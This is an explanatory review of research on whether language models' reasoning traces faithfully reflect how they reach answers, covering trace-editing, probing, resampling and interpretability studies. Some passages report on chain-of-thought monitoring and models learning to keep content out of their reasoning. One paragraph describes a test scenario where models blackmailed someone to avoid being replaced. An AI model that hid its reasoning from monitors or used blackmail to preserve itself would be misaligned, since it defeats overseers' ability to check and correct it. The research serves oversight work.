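At 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers from the model trained on correct traces came with invalid traces. In 377 of these 750 invalid traces, a step used the wrong quantity. But in 234 of the 377, the substitution left the value unchanged, and in another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In these 353 cases, the right answer still followed from the numbers in the trace, so the model could have relied on them completely, but the follow-up doesn't measure whether it did.

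*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position, treating the written tokens as an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not as a faithful explanation of the computation. The scrambled traces fit that description well.

### Changing a trace midway

The direct test of whether a model depends on its trace is to stop it partway through, edit what it has written and let it continue. In a maze with a short route and a long one, the trace could be edited so that only the long route reaches the goal. The model should then return the long route if it depends on its trace, or the short one if it plans from the maze itself. Wilson mazes are less suitable because the edited trace would have to pass through a wall, although a model that followed it there would show its dependence by giving an impossible plan. Stechly and colleagues changed the traces used for training but did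 not edit traces partway through generation.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol for arithmetic that could be adapted for the mazes. It changes one intermediate value, uses a program to calculate the answer that should now follow, and checks whether the language model gives that answer. A harmless edit serves as a control. The protocol scores every response, including those that were wrong to begin with. Measuring trace validity only among correct plans leaves out cases where a broken trace is followed by a broken plan, which is the pattern we would expect if the plan depended on the trace.

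Edits to reasoning written in ordinary language have had mixed results. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that removing the branch about the chosen move changed the move in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model, while removing the largest rejected branch changed it in at most 1.2%.

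## Reasoning models that weigh options in text

*Reasoning models* write their searches in ordinary language, whereas the maze models used a notation strict enough for a program to replay. Developers train these language models to produce a long stretch of working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. In it, a model may list several options, compare them and rule some out. This text is a generated trace, and readers tend to take it as an account of how the model chose.

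Suppose someone gives a model a railway timetable and asks for the cheapest train that arrives before noon.

| Train | Fare | Arrival | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | 11:40 | In time |
| B | £15 | 12:10 | Too late, so rule it out |
| C | £25 | 11:20 | In time, but dearer than A |

The model answers A. In an external search program, code would have compared the fares and dropped B, but here the model has only written a comparison and a statement that B is out. B's details stay in the text, the timetable stays in the prompt, and the model computes each new word from all of it. The model could have produced the same text if it had settled on A before writing the first row and then filled in a comparison to fit, or if it had written the comparison and then worked out the answer from the timetable without using it.

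Editing the text can help to tell these apart. If someone changes B's arrival to 11:50 in the model's working and lets the model continue, a model that relies on its working should answer B, and one that rechecks the timetable should answer A. But A is still the right answer and the one most users would want, so a model can fail this test of dependence by answering correctly.

### Editing a checklist before the model decides

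*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In each task, the model first fills in a structure, and a fixed rule then determines the decision from it. In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and adds up the points. If the researchers flip an item worth two points from false to true, the grade should rise by two. In the other tasks, the model answers sub-questions about a claim, writes a query to check a statement against a table, or tracks the variables in a short program to work out its result.

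The researchers put an error into the model's structure if it was right and replaced it with a correct one if it was wrong. They then asked the model for its decision again. The table shows how often the decision matched the structure, averaged over the 12 models.

| Task | Matched before the edit | Matched after the edit | Matched both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
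| Checking claims | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Tracing programs | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Where the decision had matched the original structure, it also followed the edit about three-quarters of the time for grading and tables, two-thirds for claims and half for programs. The structures clearly influenced the models, but correcting a checklist did not reliably correct the decision. Models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that removed errors, which may be partly because the cases that needed correction were hard for the models.

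The program-tracing task gives the clearest example of a model reaching its answer without relying on its trace. In the Qwen 3 family, the smallest model's answers matched its trace 26% of the time both before and after the edit. The largest model's answers matched 74% of the time before the edit and 17% after it. A larger model can more easily work out a program's result from the program itself, so a false value in the trace affects it less. Consistency alone would have made the largest model look the most faithful. In the grading task, by contrast, where the grade is hard to reach without adding up the items, the largest Qwen model followed 83% of the edits.

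Somov and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" made little difference overall and sometimes made things worse. When the model instead passed its structure to a program that computed the decision, the gap nearly closed in most cases, because ordinary code then applied the selection rule.

They also trained two models on examples that rewarded following the edit. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, accuracy on claims rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of decisions that matched the original structure rose from 72% to 93%. But the share that matched both before and after the edit fell from 31% to 29%. Training can evidently make a model's working and its answers agree without making the answers depend on the working.

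The researchers switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so these results apply to short, structured working. Long free text gives a model more room to detect and contradict an edit.

### Inserting a wrong argument

In RFEval, Han and colleagues studied the long free text that reasoning models write. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as though that model had written it, and let the model continue. They then compared the resulting response with the model's normal one.

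A model could pass by following the argument to its wrong answer, or by pointing out the flaw and no longer following the argument. If the inserted argument claimed that train B arrives at 11:50, a model could write that the timetable gives 12:10 and answer A. A model that answered A without mentioning the discrepancy, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction, would fail.

The models differed widely, with Qwen3-32B passing on 73% of the problems and gpt-oss-120b on 27.5%. Some models, including the two gpt-oss models, tended to contradict the inserted argument immediately, without acknowledging it. Qwen and DeepSeek R1 models more often failed at the end, when their reasoning supported one answer but the explanation or answer that followed gave another. Late failures are worse for someone reading a comparison of options, because the text can favour one option until the model returns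 a different one.

The average pass rate was 24% for writing code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that models have more occasions to repair errors silently in mathematics, where an error must be fixed before the solution can succeed, than in law, where several lines of argument may be defensible.

The pass rate also depended on training. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, the researchers compared versions trained on worked examples with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct final answers and the right format. Reinforcement learning lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. Similarly, one of the maze models wrote fewer valid searches as its routes improved. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found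 that accuracy did not predict the pass rate.

Outsiders can't easily repeat this test on the leading commercial models, because providers often check that nobody has altered the reasoning text. When Han and colleagues supplied the argument through the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### Reversing an agent's first step

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) edited the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Khanzadeh's program reversed the logic of the agent's first step, had the agent rewrite the remaining steps, and used another language model to judge how similar the new answer was to the old one. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the edit was substantial but the answer barely changed.

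| Type of question | Average similarity of the answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.94 | 92% |
| Science | 0.97 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 20% |

In one run, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change, and it still gave almost the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is "Reasoning Theater" and that the answer comes from what the model already knows.

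The contrast between facts and mathematics is plausible, since a model can recall a fact without working it out but has to calculate an unfamiliar sum. The exact percentages are less reliable. The paper describes a dataset of 500 questions in one place and an audit of 30 traces in another. Thirty traces are too few to produce these rates, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more.

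The conclusion also goes further than the evidence. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If the agent wrote down that correction, its answer may have depended on the corrected text. An unchanged answer shows that the altered step did not determine the answer, but the rest of the reasoning may have.

Mathematics scores well in Khanzadeh's study and poorly in RFEval because the two studies use different criteria. Khanzadeh checks only whether the answer changed. In RFEval, Han and colleagues also require the text and the answer to be consistent, and their models were better able to find and correct a planted mistake.

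### How much the last line matters

A model's answer follows its edited reasoning much more often when the edit changes the stated conclusion as well as a step leading to it. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) showed models a passage with a fact changed, such as where the comedian Jimmy Fallon was born. After the model wrote its reasoning from this passage, the researchers restored the original passage and asked for the answer.

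When the models continued from their own reasoning, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of these conflicts, even though the correct passage was in their context. When the researchers instead sent the same reasoning in a new request, with the passage placed after it, gpt-oss-20b followed the passage 78% of the time on one set of questions, up from 24%. Deleting the reasoning entirely lowered the model's accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements, so a study that only deleted text would have found no difference between them.

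Li and colleagues also examined which part of the reasoning the answer depended on. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line lowered accuracy by at most 2 points compared with keeping everything, while removing only the last line lowered it by between 2.9 and 8.5 points. In the train example, that line might be "so A is the cheapest train that arrives in time". When the model answers, it seems to rely mainly on that sentence and very little on the rows above it.

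The comparison may still be useful, because it may have determined the last line. To find out whether it did, we need to know what the model would have concluded at earlier points in the text.

### Settling before the comparison ends

One way to find out is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once. Another is to train a *probe*, a small classifier like the one in ThoughtProbe, to predict the final answer from the model's hidden states.

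Boppana and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Reasoning Theater* on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and compared the results with those of another language model that only read the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that often need little more than recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the model reading the text could. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, it cut up to 30%.

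On the easier questions, a model might write several paragraphs weighing options after it had in effect chosen one, so a reader would think the choice was still open. On the harder questions, the model's leaning took longer to settle, so more of the text came while the answer could still change. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking, where a model writes that it should reconsider, occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a great deal, so a change of mind in the text often reflected a real change in the model's leaning.

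Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* to predict whether an answer reached partway through a model's reasoning was correct. It could sometimes do this before the model had finished writing the answer. Using the probe to stop early cut the text by 24% without lowering accuracy. Much of what the models wrote afterwards was checking that rarely changed the result.

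Even if a probe decodes "A" from the first paragraph, the model may only favor A at that point, and a good argument for C could still change its answer. Forced answers are better evidence of a decision because they show what the model would answer if stopped there, but models are not usually stopped mid-sentence.

Models can also settle early in their visible answers. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, gave eight language models evidence about a cyberattack in four to six batches and asked after each batch which group was responsible. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. No model's final answer was right in more than 44% of its runs, so the early choices were usually wrong.

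### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Researchers can have the model write a new sentence instead of editing one by hand. They cut the reasoning just before the chosen sentence and let the model continue many times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means the same thing, and others begin with one that means something different. The original sentence matters a great deal if 90% of runs reach answer A with it and 40% do so with a different one, but it matters little if both figures are 90%.

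Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Thought Anchors*. In one example, a model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model first argued for 20. It then wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal as an alternative, and that sentence made the right answer far more likely. Across the problems in the paper, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

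This makes sense for a comparison of options. Once a model has decided to compare arrival times, the comparison may be almost automatic, so resampling the sentence that rules out B would probably produce the same verdict in different words. The answer could have changed at the earlier step, when the model chose what to compare.

A model may also restore a sentence that somebody removes, as Khanzadeh's agent did. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled the text until the removed idea no longer reappeared. Important planning statements kept coming back, but the outcome changed considerably once they were gone. They also found that handwritten edits had smaller and less stable effects on decisions than sentences the model had written itself. Studies that use handwritten edits may therefore overstate how independent a model's decisions are of its written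 reasoning.

They also studied a test scenario in which models sometimes chose to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The models' reasoning mentioned self-preservation. Resampling those sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, so the stated reason contributed little to the decision, even though a reader would naturally have taken it as the motive.

Resampling needs many full runs for every sentence, and it measures only the sentence's effect on what comes after it. If the answer was already fixed before the model started writing, every sentence will appear unimportant. That would be correct, but it wouldn't show what determined the answer.

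### Keeping the right explanation in play

Comparing successful traces with failed ones provides a different kind of evidence. AbductionBench collects problems in which several explanations could fit the facts, such as medical diagnoses and detective stories. Salimi and colleagues had a language model split each reasoning text into steps and score them. The table shows averages for three of the models they tested.

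| Property of the reasoning text | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation still under consideration | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Share of helpful steps | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| How thoroughly it compares explanations | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| How much of the evidence it covers | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Variety of explanations | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Nobody changed anything in these texts, so the top row can't show whether models succeed because they keep the right explanation under consideration, or what would have happened if they had dropped it earlier. A model that recognised the right diagnosis immediately would tend to mention it throughout, whether or not it needed to. Easy cases could also account for part of the difference, as with the mazes.

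The scoring adds to the problem because the judge had the right answer when it scored whether the correct explanation was still in play and whether a step was helpful. A text that ends in the right answer has to mention it somewhere, so part of the difference follows from the definition. Salimi and colleagues make this point and say they don't treat written reasoning as a faithful record of internal computation. The rows on comparison and evidence don't have this flaw, and their differences are much smaller.

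To test whether the answer depends on the written comparison, someone could take a successful trace, resample it from the point where the model considers the right explanation, and keep only continuations that reject that explanation. If the model still reached the right answer, the written comparison did not determine it.

### When the text does carry the computation

There is good evidence that models need the reasoning they write on hard problems. The simplest evidence comes from comparing their answers with and without written reasoning. Three models from one family scored as follows on NeuLR, an AbductionBench dataset that requires chaining premises together.

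| Model | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 30.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.0% | 62.0% |

The two smaller models gained about twice as much as the largest, as we would expect if writing replaces steps that a model can't complete internally. But on one task that asked for a new hypothesis, written reasoning lowered Gemma-4-E4B's score from 40.0% to 2.7%.

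A gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the content of the text matters, since the maze models also did well with swapped traces. But the models Puduppully and colleagues trained did need relevant traces on long arithmetic problems. Khanzadeh's results also suggest that content matters, because reversing the first step usually changed the answer in mathematics.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) made a harmful task difficult enough that the model had to work through it in writing, then checked whether the text revealed what the model was doing. It generally did, and models could hide what they were doing only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people. A model has trouble leaving out what it needs to write down, which is probably the best reason to read its reasoning on a hard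 task.

However, the written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it for one purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates the question of what steps a model took from the question of why it gave an answer. For example, a model might need to write out the fares and arrival times to compare eight connecting journeys. It could still favour one railway company because of a remark in the prompt, and it could do the arithmetic without mentioning that influence.

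### Newer models need the text less

Fewer problems now force a model to write out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

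The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. An older model might therefore have needed to write out a comparison of options that would take a student ten minutes, while GPT-6 Astra might be able to make the same comparison without writing it out.

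Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often it happens in ordinary use.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two abilities that may make a model harder to monitor, reasoning without text and controlling what its reasoning text contains. Models reason better without text when their initial training leaves them with lower *perplexity*, which means that they predict text more accurately. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call measures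 of both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor can follow a model, but they expect monitoring through reasoning text to become harder as models improve.

Developers can't avoid the problem by giving up some minor technique, because lowering perplexity is a basic goal of training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) argues that every leading laboratory should publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. The effect is already visible in a released model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

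Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it made other models' reasoning more relevant to their final answers. But a model that settled on train A at once and then wrote a comparison favouring A would also produce informative text. The reward makes the text a better guide to the model's answer, but editing or resampling the text would still be needed to show that the comparison decided the answer.

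## Traces assembled after the answer exists

A reasoning model writes its reasoning text before its answer, and that text may affect the answer. A trace reconstructed afterward cannot, so it can explain the answer only if it describes something the system had already used. To build such a trace, a method may search source documents, training data or the model's hidden states.

### Why a match needs a baseline

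Suppose a program answers 24 to a word problem that contains the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6. Someone reconstructing the working could propose 4 × 6, 2 × 3 × 4 or (2 + 6) × 3. All three give 24, but the program may not have used any of them.

The risk of a chance match grows with the number of paths searched. If each of n unrelated paths independently has a probability p of fitting by chance, the probability that at least one fits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, that is 1% for one path, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Accepting looser fits raises p and therefore the risk.

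A match therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, the rate at which the same search succeeds when there is nothing true to find. One way to measure this is to search for the solution to a different problem. If a search finds a path for 60% of real answers and 55% of mismatched ones, a match is almost worthless as evidence. A match rate far above the baseline rules out chance, but the system may still have reached the answer another way, because the path and the answer can match just by following from the same question.

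### Source documents: support and cause

In *TRACE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about long conversations by turning each conversation into a graph of events, linked by relations such as "causes", "before" and "updates". Suppose a user plans a trip to Lisbon, changes the destination to Porto and later asks where they are going. The system links the two plans with "updates" and lowers the Lisbon plan's validity score from 1 to 0. Before answering, it searches the graph for paths and scores them on relevance to the question, strength of links, order in time and validity. A language model then writes the answer from the best paths and the most relevant original messages.

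An optional stage searches again once the answer exists. It scores each path as

λₐAS + λ_qQS + λ_cPC + λₜTC + b,

where AS is the path's similarity to the answer, QS is its similarity to the question, PC is the strength of its links and TC is whether its events are in the right order. The λ's are weights, and b is a bonus for events that mention people or things named in the answer. The program drops any path that shares no words with the question or the answer. It never revises the answer.

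Wang and colleagues intend this stage for auditing, and it can help a user find the relevant messages quickly. However, it does not show how the answer arose, because the trace depends on the answer and has no effect on it. If the model wrongly answered "Lisbon", the search would favour paths about Lisbon. The later formula also omits the validity score that counted against the old plan before the model answered, so the user might see a genuine message about Lisbon and feel reassured.

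A message supports a claim if it is good evidence for the claim, and it causes the claim if the model would have answered differently without the message. If the user mentioned Porto in five messages, each one supports the answer "Porto", but deleting any one of them would probably change nothing. The old Lisbon message could cause a wrong answer without supporting it, because the user has since changed the plan. A reader can check support by reading the message, but checking cause requires removing the message and asking the question again.

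Wang and colleagues did something similar for the whole system by removing the graph, and with it the paths that the model receives before answering. On 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, the score from a judging model fell from 0.661 to 0.599. Those paths therefore affected some answers, but the experiment doesn't show which ones, and it doesn't test the paths found after answering.

In the paper's check of 145 annotated cases, only 42.5% of the paths retrieved after the answer counted as faithful. The figure was 65.0% for questions about a single fact and 22.5% for questions about time, where most failures involved a wrongly labelled link in the graph. The paper doesn't compare these figures with a baseline, such as paths retrieved for a deliberately wrong answer. It does give a baseline for the evidence shown before the answer. In a pilot with 22 questions, that evidence contained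 the necessary information 81.8% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a search based on similarity alone.

### Training data: matching text with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, which makes a much larger search possible. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a model's response with about 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in around 4.5 seconds. It works in five steps:

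1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and to contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
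4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the prompt and the response.

It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the response, or 23 for a typical response of 458 tokens. It sets no minimum rarity, so a response of ordinary phrases can get as many highlights, before merging, as one that copies an unusual passage. Multiplying frequencies also treats the words as independent, which makes a stock phrase containing a rare name look rarer than it is. One of the paper's examples is a statement that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. Many web pages probably use almost the same words, and the model could have learned them from any of these pages.

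A useful baseline would be to run the same search on text the model did not write, such as news articles published after its training data was collected. If those articles had just as many long matches, the matches in a response would be weak evidence of copying. The paper instead measures relevance, which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated at an average of 1.82 out of 3 for the first document. That score indicates that the document was often on the right topic, but it doesn't show that the document influenced the response.

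Liu, Blanton and colleagues make fairly modest claims for the tool. They present it as a way to explore where a model may have learned certain wording, and suggest using it to check facts, find the sources of seemingly creative phrases and study how models learn mathematics. In one example, a calculation in a model's solution to a competition problem also appears in its training data. They warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. They still think documents with matching text are likely to be influential, which is a reasonable first guess but needs a separate test.

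The direct test is to remove the text and train the model again. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word after seeing the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still finished about 40% of the passages word for word. Some of these had near-copies in the data, some could be pieced together from shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting.

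In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment while retraining a small OLMo model. The model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, although none had appeared in that exact form in its training data. If OLMoTrace had searched the original data for one of these passages, it could have found an exact match whose removal would not have changed the model's completion.

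The training data still mattered, because the new model needed similar text to finish a passage, though often no particular copy of it. When Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the share of passages the model could finish fell to about 1%.

A document can also influence a model's response without sharing a long phrase with it, for example by stating the same fact in different words. Influence functions estimate the effect of individual training examples from the model's internal calculations, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

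### Hidden states: looking for a known solution

A *latent reasoning model* takes its own hidden state as its next input, instead of writing a token and reading it back as an ordinary reasoning model does, so its intermediate steps don't appear as text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to recover the steps from these hidden states. They studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on two small language models and allowed six latent steps per problem.

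They first checked whether the models needed the latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when forced to respond without any. Replacing the states with averages taken over many problems changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On school arithmetic, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points, so they looked for solutions only there.

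Earlier research had interpreted Coconut's states on one of the puzzle sets as a search along several paths at once. The states did give some probability to several options, much as a search trace would. But according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the leading option in the first state was already the model's final answer, and the apparent search wasn't necessary. Some reasoning models that write their working in text also reach their answer early.

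To read a hidden state, they used *vocabulary projection*, which applies the model's usual method for choosing its next token to that state, and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. A program then worked backwards through a known solution (*backtracking*), looking for the final answer at the position where the model gives its answer, then for the numbers used in each step at earlier positions.

One problem is to work out how long it takes to finish three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The program found the whole solution in Coconut's states.

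| Hidden state | Numbers near the top of the ranking | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 10 | Numbers needed for 10 × 3 |
| Second | 30 | Result of 10 × 3 |
| Fourth | 5, 8 | Numbers needed for 5 × 8 |
| Fifth | 40 | Result of 5 × 8 |
| Seventh | 70 | Result of 30 + 40 |

The next table gives the match rates across the four models when the program could also take numbers from the question.

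| What the program looked for | How often it found a match |
|---|---|
| A known solution, when the model answered correctly | 65–93% |
| A known solution, when the model answered wrongly | 24–36% |
| Any of five solutions to other problems | 2–8% |

The rules for counting a match made a large difference. For Coconut built on GPT-2 Small, the program found the standard solution in 54% of correct answers. The rate rose to 65% when the program also accepted alternative solutions, and to 93% when it could take numbers from the question. The other three models had rates of only 8% to 17% without the question's numbers. Looser rules make chance matches more likely, but the baseline stayed low under the loosest rule, so chance can't account for most of the matches.

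However, the baseline was fairly easy to beat. A solution to another problem usually ends in a different number, so it probably fails the program's check for the final answer, which a correct answer passes automatically. Incorrect reasoning that uses the same question's numbers and still reaches the right answer would make a harder baseline.

The check also widens the gap between right and wrong answers. When the models answered wrongly, the right answer appeared in the top ten in only 46.5% to 56.0% of cases, so about half failed the check immediately. The published figures imply that 43% to 77% of the remaining cases contained a known solution, which is much closer to the rate for correct answers.

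One of those wrong answers shows why finding a solution is not enough to explain an output. Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The correct solution is to calculate 5 × 8 = 40 and then 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, apparently by adding the 40. The program still found the complete correct solution, because 60 appeared lower in the ranking. Although that match was genuine, the solution can't explain why Coconut answered 140.

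Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the models probably solve arithmetic problems in much the same steps as models that write out their working. They call their evidence correlational, since finding a solution in the states doesn't prove that the model used it. A failed search is also hard to interpret. In one case, the model seems to have combined two steps of the known solution, and in another to have stored 30% as 30 where the program expected 30/100.

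### Testing steps by changing the question

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, *forward chaining*, works without a known solution. It treats the highest-ranked number in each state as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In a problem about medals, one state contained 17, which could have come from either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10, because the available numbers included 22, 5 and 10.

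To choose between 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10, the program changes a number in the question and runs the model again. If it changes 10 to 12, the first formula still gives 17, but the second gives 15. Changing 22 wouldn't help, because both results would change by the same amount. In the actual test, 22 − 5 predicted the new number in all three attempts, while 5 + 22 − 10 did so only once.

For Coconut built on GPT-2 Small, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three attempts, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the method may work less well on models that, unlike these, were not trained on written solutions.

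This is stronger evidence than backtracking because it involves an intervention. It shows that a number in the hidden state depends on the question in the way a particular sum predicts. But changing the question could affect the state and the answer separately. To test whether the answer depends on the state, researchers have to change the state while keeping the question fixed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite another team that did this with a CODI model and confirmed that the model needed its intermediate results.

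### Changing the rhyme inside a model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made changes of this kind in a study of rhyme in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced back from the finished word "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

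Up to this point, the trace was another reconstruction. The researchers then changed the features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The words earlier in the line changed too. After a first line about moonlight, the model had originally written about a peaceful night. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it described the path of a lone white rabbit.

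Suppressing the "rabbit" feature is better evidence of how the model normally works, because the model had activated that feature itself. Strongly injecting a feature shows that the model can write towards a word, but it might do that even if it usually chose its rhymes later. Neither experiment shows what rule the model used to choose "rabbit" over "habit", so the study found candidates and their effects but not a complete search trace.

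Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their copy of the model may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. They chose their case studies from prompts where their tracing method worked, and they say it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Rhyme planning in other models

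*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that predicting a future word from a model's hidden state doesn't show that the model planned it. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has no need to plan, but a probe could still predict its later numbers. The paper counts something as a plan only if it causes both the later word and earlier words that prepare for it.

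Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One simple task was to write "an" before "accountant". Boosting the features for "accountant" helped models that had failed this task, while boosting random features did not. In couplets, they changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without intervention. But the line written under the intervention led to the new rhyme no more easily than the original line did. The larger models therefore seem to have carried a rhyme forward without preparing for it much.

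*What's the plan?* (2026) describes another way to test whether a model prepares for a rhyme. Researchers take a finished line, remove the earlier text that set up the rhyme and have the model fill in the last word again. If the model wrote the line to end in "trick", it should fill in "trick" more often there than in lines it wrote to end in other rhymes.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the line-break effect in four smaller open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing features at the line break didn't redirect the rhyme. When the model had a whole line to write, the injected word usually became the first word of the line and the rhyme didn't change. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, the changes worked almost only at the end of the prompt.

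Random features, which serve as a baseline, also had their greatest effect at that location, so the location alone tells us little about planning. But their effects were much smaller. In one model, a random feature raised the probability of its own preferred word to at most 0.0000036, compared with 0.48 for the word injected by the rhyme feature.

Jacopin's method of finding features differed from Anthropic's and might have missed a plan at the line break. A further test avoided this problem by replacing the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats the results as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not as a refutation. The replacement test makes it less likely that missed features alone explain why Jacopin's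 results differ from Anthropic's, and these models may be too small to plan their rhymes.

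## Logs and explanations in law and auditing

Researchers can rerun a model or change its internal signals to find out why it gave an answer. An auditor checking a purchase, or a rejected customer, usually has only the company's records and stated reasons. European Union law already treats keeping logs and explaining decisions as separate duties.

### Two duties in the EU AI Act

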